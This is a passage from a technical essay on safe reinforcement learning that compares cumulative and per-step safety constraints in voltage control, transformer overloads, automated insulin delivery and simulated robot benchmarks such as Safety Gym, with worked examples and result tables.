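Ten-minute averages also hide short dips. Markiewicz and Klajn define a dip as a fall to between 90% and 1% of the declared voltage that lasts at most a minute. If the voltage falls to 1% for a full minute and is normal for the other nine, the ten-minute average (the square root of the mean squared voltage) is still about 95% of nominal. A dip that stops every motor in a factory can therefore satisfy both limits. The standard covers dips separately but gives only indicative values for them.

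The opposite problem is a supply that stays near the edge of the permitted range. A constant voltage at 90% of nominal meets both limits every week. Markiewicz and Klajn propose also requiring the average over the whole test period to stay within 5% of nominal, which would rule out a persistent deviation that the limits on individual readings allow.

### When a deep dip and a shallow one cost the same

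Researchers who train voltage controllers often add up the violations instead. Su and colleagues describe a controller whose cost at each step counts only deviations beyond 5% of nominal:

$$c_t=\sum_i \max\left(|v_{i,t}-1|-0.05,\;0\right)$$

Here $v_{i,t}$ is the voltage at point $i$ of the network, as a fraction of its nominal value. With one point and one-minute steps, a short, deep dip can add up to the same total as a long, shallow one.

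| Event | Cost per minute | Duration | Total cost | Motor torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage falls to 55% | 0.40 | 1 minute | 0.40 | 30% of normal |
| Voltage falls to 94% | 0.01 | 40 minutes | 0.40 | 88% of normal |

A limit on the undiscounted total accepts or rejects both events together, even though most equipment runs normally at 94% of nominal voltage, while 55% can stall a motor. According to Markiewicz and Klajn, most three-phase motors need at least 70% of nominal voltage to start even a light load.

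The sum also doesn't show where a violation occurs. One street at 55% for a minute adds as much to the sum as 40 streets at 94% for a minute, but equipment is likely to fail only in the first case.

Squaring each excess makes the deep dip count 40 times as much as the shallow one (0.16 against 0.004). The controller could still offset the deep dip by avoiding many small violations elsewhere. A limit on the depth at every step would rule out the deep dip, if the steps are short enough to detect it.

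*Physics-Informed Graph-Based Safe RL with Constraint-Specific Critics for Community Battery Coordination* (2026) reports the size of violations, their frequency and line overloading separately, so readers can tell a controller with many trivial violations from one with a few serious ones.

### Lines and transformers can carry a short overload

Current heats a line or transformer in proportion to the square of the load. An overheated line sags and may touch a tree, and heat makes a transformer's insulation age faster. Both warm up gradually, like the rooms in the cooling examples, so how long they can carry an overload depends on their time constant and how hot they already are.

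Set the temperature rise at full rated load to 1. A line that has run at 70% load for hours has a rise of $0.7^2=0.49$. If its load jumps to 120%, the rise moves towards 1.44 and reaches 1 after

$$\tau\ln\left(\frac{1.44-0.49}{1.44-1}\right)\approx 0.77\,\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the time constant. The table assumes 15 minutes for an overhead line and three hours for the oil in a large transformer, which are plausible values. Wind, air temperature and design can change them considerably.

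| Load before | Load during the overload | Time until the line reaches its limit | Time until the oil reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120% | 12 minutes | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| 90% | 120% | 5 minutes | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| 70% | 150% | 5 minutes | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| 100% | 120% | None | None |

(A transformer's windings heat up faster than its oil, so its safe time may be shorter.)

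The same overload can therefore be safe or dangerous, depending on the load before it. A per-step limit on current at the rated load would forbid all the overloads in the table, while a limit on the daily average load could permit one that lasts for hours. A better rule limits the temperature at every step, estimating it from recent loads and the weather. A budget over a few minutes can roughly approximate this temperature limit for the line, and a budget over a longer period can do so for the transformer.

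Transformer insulation ages cumulatively. A common engineering rule is that the ageing rate doubles for every 6°C rise at the hottest point of the winding. One hour at 12°C above the rated temperature then uses as much of the insulation's life as four hours at the rated temperature. If the next six hours are 6°C below it, they use only three hours of life, so the total over the seven hours is the same as at the rated temperature. An operator could therefore limit total ageing over a year, but would still need a temperature limit at every step to prevent immediate damage.

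### Battery charge is a running total with limits at every step

A battery's charge is a running total of the energy put in, minus the energy taken out and losses. Limits on that charge must still hold at every step, as with the fuel tank discussed earlier.

Shields suit these limits well because a simple calculation shows how an action will change the charge. Su and colleagues describe a shield that replaces any action that would completely fill or drain the battery. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, the charge must stay within its permitted range at every step, and the controller also incurs an end-of-day penalty proportional to the squared difference between the final charge and a target. The charge can therefore vary within that range during the day, but the penalty encourages the controller to bring it near the target by the end.

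Protecting the battery can cause a problem elsewhere in the grid. Suppose the battery holds 1 megawatt-hour above its minimum and the controller calls for 4 megawatts for half an hour, which is 2 megawatt-hours. The shield must stop the battery after 15 minutes, and the remaining energy must come from other sources.

*Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (2026) reports simulations in which parked electric cars supported the local voltage. At a single charging hub, the number of available cars and their charge mattered more than the control strategy. Under heavy load, voltage violations continued in every configuration with one hub. A stricter constraint would not have helped, because the hub lacked the capacity to prevent the violations.

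### Device limits at each step, network limits in total

Several recent controllers enforce device limits at every step but limit only the total of voltage violations and overloads. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) first restricts the settings of generators, batteries and other equipment to their permitted ranges. It then adds voltage violations, overloads and failures of the power-flow calculation into one weighted cost, which it limits using a Lagrange multiplier. The weights matter a great deal because, before weighting, a 10-point overload counts as 10, while a voltage violation of 10% of nominal counts as only 0.1 if the voltage is expressed as a fraction of nominal.

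As in the cooling plants, a program can check a device's setting in advance, but the voltage is harder to check because it also depends on what every customer is doing. Breaking a limit may still be unsafe even if the limit is hard to check. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) describes voltage limits as strict at every energised point of the network, yet trains its controller under a limit on the expected total cost.

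Pan and colleagues make a similar choice for a controller that runs a data centre with its own power supply. They use expected budgets for unfinished computing work, overheating and power imbalance. A budget suits the first two because some of the work can wait and the server room takes time to warm up. A mismatch between supply and demand has to be corrected immediately, so the limit on power imbalance should apply at every step.

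Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, check both kinds of limit at every step. They control electronic devices that move power between parts of a network. A fixed calculation adjusts each action to satisfy the devices' physical limits. A trained classifier then predicts whether the combined actions would violate the network's limits. If it predicts a violation, a second policy supplies corrective actions. This second check offers only a probabilistic guarantee, because the classifier can be wrong.

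### What learning experiments have found

Pan and colleagues also tested a cumulative method against a per-step standard. Their controller schedules 54 generators in a simulated transmission network over a day of 48 half-hour steps. It must avoid overloading lines and keep enough reserve, which is spare generating capacity for emergencies. The standard allows no violation of either requirement at any step.

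Researchers trained one policy with PPO to minimise operating cost alone, and another with Lagrange multipliers for overloads and reserve shortfalls. They tested both under normal conditions and under two kinds of stress.

| Measure | PPO | PPO with multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost per day | £1.58 million | £3.50 million |
| Reserve shortfall rate | 7% | 0% |
| Overload rate, normal conditions | 36% | 6% |
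| Overload rate, line capacity cut by 15% | 49% | 16% |
| Overload rate, demand raised by 15% | 41% | 9% |

The multipliers eliminated reserve shortfalls and prevented most overloads, but operating costs more than doubled. A rule that used the cheapest generators first and ignored line limits cost £2.89 million a day, and keeping every generator running cost £4.34 million. Much of plain PPO's apparent saving therefore came with violations that a real operator could not accept.

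The policy with multipliers met the strict standard for reserves in these tests but failed it for overloads. Each step lasts half an hour, which is long enough for a line to overheat in all the overload examples above. The overload rate does not measure the size of the violations, so a 6% rate might mean slight overloads or dangerous ones. The experiment also does not show how a policy with a shield would have performed.

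*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports that a learned controller for switching network connections kept the monthly voltage violation ratio below 0.5%, compared with 1.5% to 4.3% without intervention. These ratios do not show how far voltages went outside their limits during the remaining violations.

A per-step method did better than penalties in *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025). One controller had a safety layer that corrected actions that would cause unsafe voltages, while two others received penalties for violations. The safety layer kept the violation cost at zero throughout training. The other two controllers began with high violation costs and reduced them only after about 500 episodes. The controller with the safety layer also learned more efficiently and came closer to the best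 policy, partly because violations did not disrupt its learning.

The safety layer barely helped in the driving tests because its crash cost gave no signal before the last step. Voltage, by contrast, is a continuous reading that responds to changes in power, so the layer can calculate in advance which way to adjust an action. Su and colleagues recommend safety layers for voltage control for a similar reason. But they caution that the usual linear approximation may be inaccurate in a strongly nonlinear system, so zero violations in a simulation do not guarantee zero on a real grid. The experiment compared the layer only with penalties, so it does not show how a policy trained under a cumulative budget would have performed.

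## Insulin dosing, where a slow process has one dangerous side

In insulin dosing, a cumulative constraint suits high blood glucose, which mostly does its damage over years, but not low blood glucose, which can kill within hours. The rule that slow systems suit cumulative constraints therefore fails for low glucose, even though blood glucose changes over minutes and hours, much more slowly than voltage.

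In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Many patients use an automated insulin delivery system, which combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that sets the dose. The pump delivers a steady background flow and adds larger doses for meals or high readings.

### An insulin dose is irreversible

Insulin delivered under the skin has its strongest effect about 60 minutes later, according to Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*. A pump can stop adding insulin, but it cannot remove what it has already delivered. Controllers therefore often track "insulin on board", the part of earlier doses that has yet to act. A simple curve with a peak at 60 minutes leaves this share of a dose still to act after $t$ minutes:

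$$\left(1+\frac{t}{60}\right)e^{-t/60}$$

That is 91% after half an hour, 41% after two hours and 9% after four.

Suppose each unit of insulin eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The reading is 220, the controller aims for 120, and it gives 2 units. Half an hour later the reading is still 211, so a controller that ignores insulin on board gives another 1.8 units. Doctors call this mistake insulin stacking. For about two hours, every reading is then within the usual target range of 70 to 180. But glucose falls below 70 a little over three hours after the first dose, below 54 some 40 minutes later, and heads for 29. (This ignores food and the body's own defences, and assumes that the background insulin exactly balances the glucose that the liver releases.)

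The pump can offset some of the fall by suspending its background insulin, but this also works slowly. Suspending a background flow of 1 unit an hour raises glucose by only 5 mg/dL in the first hour. To keep this patient above 70, the pump must stop within about 2 hours and 10 minutes of the first dose, when the reading is a healthy 110. After that, the patient is outside the feasible set of any controller that can adjust only insulin, and needs sugar to avoid the low.

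A building warms slowly, which gives the controller time to correct a mistake. Insulin also acts slowly, but much of the time for correcting a wrong dose passes before its effect shows in the glucose readings.

Kushwaha and colleagues give a maximum dose per step as a medical example of an instantaneous constraint. This cap might not prevent stacking, since both doses in the example are modest. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) adds a short waiting period after each dose, which helps if the wait is long enough. A per-step limit on the glucose forecast is a more direct safeguard.

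### What the clinical targets permit

In 2019, an international consensus set targets for how much time patients should spend in each glucose range, as *Time in range* describes. The American Diabetes Association's *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* (2024) uses these targets and recommends assessing whether patients meet them over 14 days of sensor readings.

| Glucose, mg/dL | Most adults | Equivalent per day | Older adults |
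|---|---|---|---|
| Above 250 | Under 5% of the time | 1 hour 12 minutes | Under 10% |
| Above 180 | Under 25% | 6 hours | Under 50% |
| 70 to 180 | Over 70% | 16 hours 48 minutes | Over 50% |
| Below 70 | Under 4% | 58 minutes | Under 1% |
| Below 54 | Under 1% | 14 minutes | Under 1% |

These targets are cumulative limits, and they allow less time at more extreme glucose levels. Most adults may spend six times as long above the range as below it. Time in range does not earn extra time outside it.

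One percent of 14 days is 3 hours and 22 minutes, and a patient could spend all of that time below 54 in one night. Low readings that last two to four hours may lead to seizures, according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*. A patient could therefore have a seizure and still meet every target in the table. The targets also set no minimum reading, so a minute at 30 counts the same as a minute at 53. The European voltage rules, by contrast, add an outer limit to their weekly allowance.

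Doctors treat the 4% as a maximum rather than an allowance. The *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* says that time below range should be as close to zero as possible, and the American Diabetes Association recommends changing or easing treatment when a patient exceeds the limits. By contrast, a policy trained using a Lagrange multiplier with a 4% limit could drift towards 58 minutes of low glucose a day if that earned more reward.

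### Years of damage above, hours below

Doctors have long judged high glucose by an average, using the A1C blood test, which reflects a patient's mean glucose over the previous two to three months. In a large trial that the American Diabetes Association describes, one group had a mean A1C of about 7%, which corresponds to a mean glucose of 154 mg/dL, and the other about 9%, or 212 mg/dL. Damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves developed or progressed at rates 50–76% lower in the first group. Some of this benefit lasted two decades, even though the groups' difference in glucose later disappeared.

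Average glucose is a poor guide to dangerous lows because high readings offset low ones. A patient who spends 80% of the time at 180 mg/dL and 20%, nearly five hours a day, at a dangerous 50 mg/dL has a mean of 154 mg/dL. In *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the harm from high glucose as mainly chronic and cumulative, and the harm from low glucose as acute. They note that severe low glucose can be fatal within six hours.

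Doctors will accept more high glucose in older adults to prevent lows. The targets for this group allow six more hours a day above 180 than the standard targets do, and 43 fewer minutes below 70.

One variable can therefore need two kinds of constraint. With $g_t$ for glucose at step $t$, $N$ for the number of steps in 14 days and $H$ for the number of steps the controller looks ahead, a simple version is

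$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[g_t>180]\le 0.25\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{0\le h\le H} g_{t+h}\ge 70\ \text{ for every } t$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. As in the cooling plants, the controller can enforce the second constraint only as well as it can forecast.

High glucose can also be an emergency. *Effects of statins on glycemic control and cardiovascular events* gives the usual definition of a hyperosmolar hyperglycaemic state, in which glucose reaches about 600 mg/dL and the blood becomes dangerously concentrated. A per-step ceiling well below 600 mg/dL would help prevent this.

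Such a ceiling would not reliably prevent diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The glucose threshold for diagnosing it is only about 200 mg/dL, which many patients reach after a meal. A controller therefore also needs a limit on how long it may withhold insulin, and ideally a measurement of ketones, the acids that build up.

### Suspending insulin before the low

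Many pumps already enforce a per-step rule for low glucose. The earlier type, low-glucose suspend, stops background insulin when the glucose reading falls to a threshold. Predictive suspension, a type of shield, stops it when a forecast shows a low is coming.

*Severe Hypoglycemia* describes the rule in one such pump, the MiniMed 640G. The patient sets a low limit. The pump suspends insulin if glucose is no more than 70 mg/dL above that limit and the pump predicts that it will be within 20 mg/dL of it in 30 minutes. Delivery resumes within two hours, which also reduces the risk of ketoacidosis.

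Applied to the stacked doses from before, with a low limit of 60 and perfect forecasts, the two rules give very different results:

| Rule | Reading when the pump stops | Lowest reading |
|---|---|---|
| No suspension | Never stops | 29 |
| Suspend at the low limit | 60 | 48 |
| Suspend on the forecast | 101 | 67 |

The predictive rule does better because it stops the pump 70 minutes earlier, while the reading still looks perfectly safe.

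Good evidence from patients supports this approach. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* identified 11 studies of the two kinds of suspension, with 1,130 participants. Ten were randomised trials, although device makers funded or otherwise supported eight of the 11. *The Evolution of Insulin Administration in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that threshold suspension reduced low glucose while overall control remained stable.

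### Reinforcement learning with a forecast check

Learned controllers have mostly treated simulated patients. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether a cumulative limit still protects patients the policy has not seen. They used a simulator from the UVA/Padova family, which models how glucose and insulin move through the body. They trained eight algorithms under a limit on expected total cost, where the cost combined predicted glucose risk over the next two hours with penalties for intervening too often. Each policy learned from one simulated patient over one-day runs and then treated nine others for seven days.

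On the new patients, seven of the eight algorithms lost 8 to 13 percentage points of time in range. The eighth was below 40% on both the training and new patients. Meeting a cumulative limit on the training patient is therefore weak evidence that a policy will meet it on someone with a different sensitivity to insulin.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that predicts how each candidate action will affect glucose. It penalises predicted highs and actions whose lowest predicted value is below 80, which leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit. The table compares time in range for PPO with a multiplier and constrained policy optimization (CPO), both also used in the driving studies.

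| New patients | PPO alone | PPO with shield | CPO alone | CPO with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes | 77.5% | 85.6% | 80.8% | 85.5% |
| Type 2 diabetes, with a pump | 78.8% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 95.1% |
| Type 2 diabetes, without a pump | 77.3% | 81.8% | 74.9% | 80.0% |

They prove that if the forecast overestimates glucose by at most 10 mg/dL with some probability, an action that passes the check keeps glucose above 70 mg/dL over the forecast period with at least that probability. But the shield only makes actions that fail the check less likely, so the policy can still choose one. They also switch off the forecast check between 60 and 80 mg/dL, where noise caused needless corrections, so the proof does not cover the range in which a low begins.

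A simpler shield with fixed thresholds often made the results worse. It responded to high readings with aggressive doses, which caused lows, and then recommended food, which caused new highs. Enforcing the upper limit too strictly at every step can therefore cause lows, which are more dangerous than highs.

The forecast also has to extend far enough ahead. Huang and colleagues simulate 30 possible 30-minute sequences of doses and discard any that they predict will take glucose below 54. Their controller kept simulated adults in range 72.5% of the time, 2.5 points more than their baseline, without more severe highs or lows. But only 9% of a dose has acted after 30 minutes, according to the curve above, so the check mostly detects lows caused by earlier doses. A two-hour forecast would cover 59% of the dose's effect.

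### Equal time in range, unequal danger

Zhang and colleagues compared three reinforcement learning algorithms with a predictive controller. Commercial pumps already use this type of controller, but the one in this study relied on a learned model. All four methods had the same per-step limits on the size of a dose and on how quickly it could change. The predictive controller kept the blood glucose of ten simulated patients in range 77.6% of the time and below range 3.8% of the time. PPO, one of the reinforcement learning algorithms, kept it in range only 23.9% of the time.

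The SAC algorithm had about the same time in range as the predictive controller, but its time below range was about 10 percentage points higher. Time in range can therefore fail to reflect the more dangerous violations, which per-step dose limits did not prevent. Elsewhere, the paper reports SAC's time below range as 25.8%, which is hard to reconcile with this result because its time in range and time below range would then add up to more than 100%.

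Results with the predictive controller also varied widely between patients, which its average did not show. Zhang and colleagues reported separate results for the 20% of patients who had the most low glucose.

| Condition | Average time in range | Average time below range | Time below range, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 77.6% | 3.8% | 11.0% |
| 5% of sensor readings missing | 72.3% | 9.2% | 37.4% |
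| Doses delayed by five minutes | 72.7% | 8.6% | 34.0% |

In normal operation, the average time below range meets the clinical limit of 4%, but the worst fifth of patients spend more than two and a half hours a day below range. The averages imply that the other patients spend about 2% of their time below range in all three conditions, so nearly all the extra low glucose affects the same small share of patients. The clinical targets apply to individuals, so an average over patients cannot show that a controller meets them.

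Letting reinforcement learning suggest doses to the predictive controller reduced time below range for the worst fifth of patients from 11.0% to 6.7% in normal operation. Average time below range rose slightly, from 3.8% to 4.0%, so a designer who looked only at averages would have rejected the version that was safer for the patients most at risk.

### What simulated patients cannot establish

The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal testing of glucose controllers, according to *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025). The simulator is therefore suitable for rejecting bad controllers before they reach people, but good results in simulation do not show that a controller is safe for patients.

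Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make their forecasts wrong. Their predictor had an average error of only 2.8 mg/dL over two hours, but its training and test data came from the same simulator. A real patient may also exercise, fall ill or have a blocked pump tube.

There is much less evidence from people. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes a pilot randomised study of a neural-network controller. With it, participants spent 86.1% of their time in the target glucose range and 1.9% below 70 mg/dL, compared with 87.5% and 1.8% with a standard predictive controller. The neural network needed a sixth of the computation but did not improve glucose control.

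Short simulations also reveal little about rare events. The main tests by Zhang and colleagues covered 64,296 minutes, or about 45 simulated days. If a controller caused one life-threatening low per patient per year, a test that long would have only about a 12% chance of including one.

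## Simulated robots trained under both kinds of constraint

Few of the experiments so far compared a cumulative constraint with a per-step one on the same task with the same kind of policy. Research on simulated robots comes closer, because much of it uses one family of tasks and reports the same two numbers, reward and cost.

### Safety Gym and its budget of 25

The family began in 2019 with Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A robot must move through a cluttered space to reach a series of goals, press buttons or push a box. The robot is a point that can turn and move, a car with two driven wheels, or a four-legged machine called Doggo. The clutter includes hazard zones on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot enters a hazard zone or touches something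 it should avoid, and 0 otherwise. The layout changes at random before each run.

In Ray and colleagues' original experiments, every run lasted 1,000 steps and the limit on expected total cost was 25, with no discounting. A policy could therefore be unsafe on 2.5% of its steps on average and still meet the limit. The benchmark has no fixed limit, so designers choose their own.

Later researchers adopted the figure. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept it in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a successor that adds tasks such as running under a speed limit. Some papers used other limits. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), for example, used zero for the box-pushing tasks.

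The budget of 25 limits the average cost per run. A policy that spends all 1,000 steps inside a hazard zone in one out of every 40 runs, and is safe in the other 39, has an expected cost of exactly 25. So does a policy that touches a hazard on 25 separate steps in every run.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to this in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. They propose measuring the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in each run and averaging it over runs. The average is 25 for the policy with rare disasters and 1 for the policy that clips hazards.

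The rare disasters may also all start from the same layout. If one layout in 40 places the robot in a narrow gap between hazards, the policy can be unsafe there and still meet the budget. In a warehouse with that layout, the robot would be unsafe on every run.

Trained policies often exceed even a limit on average cost. In Ji and colleagues' tests, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a mean cost above the limit of 25 in 7 of 26 single-robot tasks.

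### One multiplier for each state

A per-step constraint must hold from every starting state, not just on average across them. Training with a cumulative constraint takes one Lagrange multiplier, because there is only one total to limit. Separate constraints for each state need a multiplier each, and a robot whose position and speed vary continuously has infinitely many states.

A single multiplier can fail even with only two states. Suppose the expected future cost from each state is limited to 0.1. In the first state, a shortcut through a hazard earns 10 extra reward and has an expected cost of 0.3. In the second, a path near a hazard earns 2 extra reward and has an expected cost of 0.08, which is within the limit. Each state also has a slower route with no cost. The multiplier must be above 33 to deter the robot from the forbidden shortcut, but below 25 to keep the permitted path worthwhile.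 Using a separate multiplier for each state, 40 in the first and 0 in the second, solves the problem.

Feasible Actor-Critic, one of the methods in the driving tests, uses a neural network to compute the multipliers. The network takes a state as input and outputs the penalty weight for that state. Training adjusts this penalty weight the same way it would adjust a single multiplier.

These networks are hard to train. Even a single multiplier tends to oscillate, because it reacts only after the policy has changed. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* (Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) explains why a network makes this worse. Raising the penalty in a hazard zone can also raise it on the safe floor nearby, because the network generalises between similar states. Once the policy avoids a hazard, its recent experience includes few states near the hazard, so further training can erase the penalty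 there. The usual update also changes penalties only indirectly, through the network's weights, so a penalty may change by more or less than intended.

### A penalty that responds at once

Zhang and colleagues address the delay by adding a squared penalty. Let $e(x)$ be the amount by which the expected discounted future cost from state $x$ exceeds its limit, $\lambda(x)$ the multiplier for that state, and $\rho$ a penalty factor. When $e(x)$ is positive, the penalty is

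$$\lambda(x)\,e(x)+\frac{\rho}{2}\,e(x)^2$$

With a multiplier of 1, an excess of 0.3 and a penalty factor of 5, the ordinary method applies a penalty of 1 for each further unit of expected cost until the next multiplier update. The squared term immediately raises this rate to $1+5\times 0.3=2.5$. The immediate increase matters because the multiplier network in these experiments updates only once every 200 policy steps.

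The new multiplier should then be

$$\max\{\lambda(x)+\rho\,e(x),\,0\}$$

which is also 2.5 in this example. Zhang and colleagues train the network to output this number by minimising the squared difference, as in ordinary regression. During training, the penalty factor grows by 1% whenever violations are still too large, up to a maximum of 5.

Unlike the zero budget in the Brussels heating simulation, the limit of 0.1 on expected future cost in these experiments lets the multipliers fall again. It is still much stricter than the usual budget of 25, which allows 25 unsafe steps in 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady rate of one unsafe step in 1,000 reaches the 0.1 limit.

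The method applies a separate cumulative limit at each state, so it still depends on how long a violation lasts. For example, the learned multipliers inside an obstacle zone fell as the robot's speed rose, because a faster robot leaves sooner and has fewer unsafe steps ahead.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge and that any limit of the resulting policies is optimal. The proof assumes that the network can represent the multipliers exactly and that reward and future cost are suitably curved functions of the policy. Neural-network policies generally don't meet the second assumption, so the experiments are better evidence of how the method performs in practice.

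### Results with multiplier networks

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with seven others on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks involving speed limits, goals, circular tracks and buttons. They trained each method five times. Five of the seven others used the same underlying algorithm, SAC, with different safety mechanisms.

In the learning curves, both a single multiplier and an ordinary multiplier network oscillated strongly. In the button tasks, the single multiplier allowed severe violations, while the ordinary network made the policy too cautious and lowered its reward. Per-state multipliers alone therefore did not balance reward and safety well. The augmented method was more stable and had the best overall balance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the regression with the usual update but kept the squared penalty, the oscillations grew again, so the regression also helped.

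These results do not show how much reward is lost by using a per-step limit, because the paper presents them as curves and as averages rescaled separately for each task. On the rescaled cost axis, the lowest score means the lowest cost among the eight methods, which may still be above zero. The improvement over a single multiplier also combines the effects of per-state limits and a new way to train them.

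### The worst future violation instead of the sum

In *Safe Score Matching*, published in September 2026, Li and colleagues instead predict the worst violation that lies ahead. Let $h(s)$ be a safety reading that is positive during a violation and zero or negative otherwise, and let $s'$ be the state that follows $s$. The sum of future costs and the worst future reading have different recursions:

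$$F(s)=c(s)+\gamma F(s')\qquad\text{and}\qquad V(s)=\max\{h(s),\,V(s')\}$$

The recursion on the left adds the current cost to the discounted future total. The one on the right takes the larger of the current reading and the worst later one. The table applies both, without discounting, to a five-step run in which each reading is the robot's speed minus the speed limit.

| Step | Reading | Sum of readings from here on | Unsafe steps from here on | Worst reading from here on |
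|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −1.3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

At step 1, the sum of raw readings is negative because slow steps offset fast ones. The number of unsafe steps avoids this error but doesn't measure how fast the robot went. The worst reading shows the violation from step 1 and its size. In a safe run, it also shows the remaining margin, whereas the number of unsafe steps is zero no matter how close the robot came to the limit.

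The maximum ignores duration, though. Exceeding the limit by 0.5 for 100 steps gives the same maximum as exceeding it by 0.5 for one step. This makes no difference if the policy can avoid every violation. If it can't, and harm builds up over time as heat does in an electrical transformer, the sum better predicts the damage.

In practice, Li and colleagues discount the maximum so that learning converges:

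$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V(s')\}$$

This can again hide late violations. Suppose a robot is 0.4 below the limit at every step until an unavoidable violation of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value turns positive only 80 steps before the violation, so the method would classify all earlier states as safe. Li and colleagues used 0.99 for their speed-limit tasks and 0.999 for their flight tasks. In this example, a factor of 0.999 extends the warning to 810 steps, which is longer than any of the flights.

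### Left, right or into the obstacle

A state is in some policy's feasible set exactly when the lowest worst reading any policy can achieve from it, calculated without discounting, is zero or less. Safe Score Matching estimates this value by comparing eight candidate actions. If the estimate is zero or less, training steers the policy towards higher reward among the actions it predicts to be safe. Otherwise, training steers the policy towards a smaller worst violation. The method needs no Lagrange multiplier. In a state where a violation is unavoidable, a multiplier would rise at every update because no policy could bring the excess to zero.

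Safe actions can form separate groups. For example, a drone may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of the two routes leads straight into it. Many learned policies choose actions from a Gaussian, a bell curve around a single value, which is poorly suited to such situations. Li and colleagues use a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into an action in five steps. In one of their simulations, drones started from almost the same position, and some passed on the left while others passed on the right.

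The safety of the result depends on the accuracy of the learned estimates. If they are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the method can misclassify an unsafe state as safe only if that state's true worst reading is between 0 and $\varepsilon$. Li and colleagues do not prove that the error stays within $\varepsilon$, and their analysis assumes that each action has a predictable outcome.

### How much reward the per-step form costs

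The closest comparison uses a navigation task with a fixed layout, in which a car drives to goals and avoids hazard zones. Li and colleagues trained diffusion policies under each kind of limit, and Gaussian policies under a cumulative limit.

| Constraint | Policy | Reward | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total at most 5 | Gaussian | 30.89 | 8.25 |
| Expected total at most 0 | Gaussian | 29.01 | 5.67 |
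| Expected total at most 5 | Diffusion | 36.25 | 1.58 |
| Expected total at most 0 | Diffusion | 36.34 | 1.27 |
| Every step (Safe Score Matching) | Diffusion | 36.10 | 1.00 |

Among the diffusion policies, the per-step form reduced reward by less than 1% and cost by 21–37%. Switching from a Gaussian to a diffusion policy had a much larger effect, raising reward by 17% and cutting cost by 81% with a budget of 5.

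The small difference in reward may not be real. When Li and colleagues varied three settings of Safe Score Matching one at a time, its reward ranged from 35.36 to 36.10 and its cost from 0.52 to 1.05. Tuning alone can therefore change reward by more than the gap between the two formulations.

Li and colleagues also tested five methods on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with speed limits. Swimmer is a jointed swimming robot, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner. Each value is the mean and standard deviation over five separately trained policies.

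| Method | Constraint | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | Expected total at most 25 | 31 ± 7 | 27.9 ± 21.3 | 2,631 ± 107 | 28.3 ± 12.5 |
| ALGD (diffusion) | Expected total at most 25 | 49 ± 4 | 6.5 ± 2.4 | 2,695 ± 99 | 42.0 ± 39.7 |
| RESPO | Every step | 37 ± 1 | 8.4 ± 1.3 | 2,323 ± 323 | 8.4 ± 3.9 |
| RAC | Every step | 75 ± 57 | 14.5 ± 28.4 | 5,014 ± 3,781 | 391.7 ± 536.3 |
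| Safe Score Matching (diffusion) | Every step | 45 ± 6 | 0.5 ± 0.4 | 2,754 ± 13 | 0.0 ± 0.1 |

Safe Score Matching earned 8% less reward than ALGD, the other diffusion method, on Swimmer and 2% more on HalfCheetah. Both differences are small relative to the spread between trained policies.

In these tasks, a per-step limit could hardly reduce reward much compared with a cumulative one. A budget of 25 lets the robot exceed the speed limit on only 2.5% of its steps. If reward is roughly proportional to speed, even moving at twice the speed limit on all those steps would add only about 2.5% to the total reward. The per-step limit could reduce reward much more in a task where a few unsafe steps open up a long shortcut.

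Imposing any limit at all reduces reward far more. Across 18 Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues found that PPO with a multiplier earned on average 24% as much reward as unconstrained PPO. In Ji and colleagues' speed-limit tasks, the multiplier cut reward by 45% and safety cost by 98%.

### Fewer violations, but rarely none

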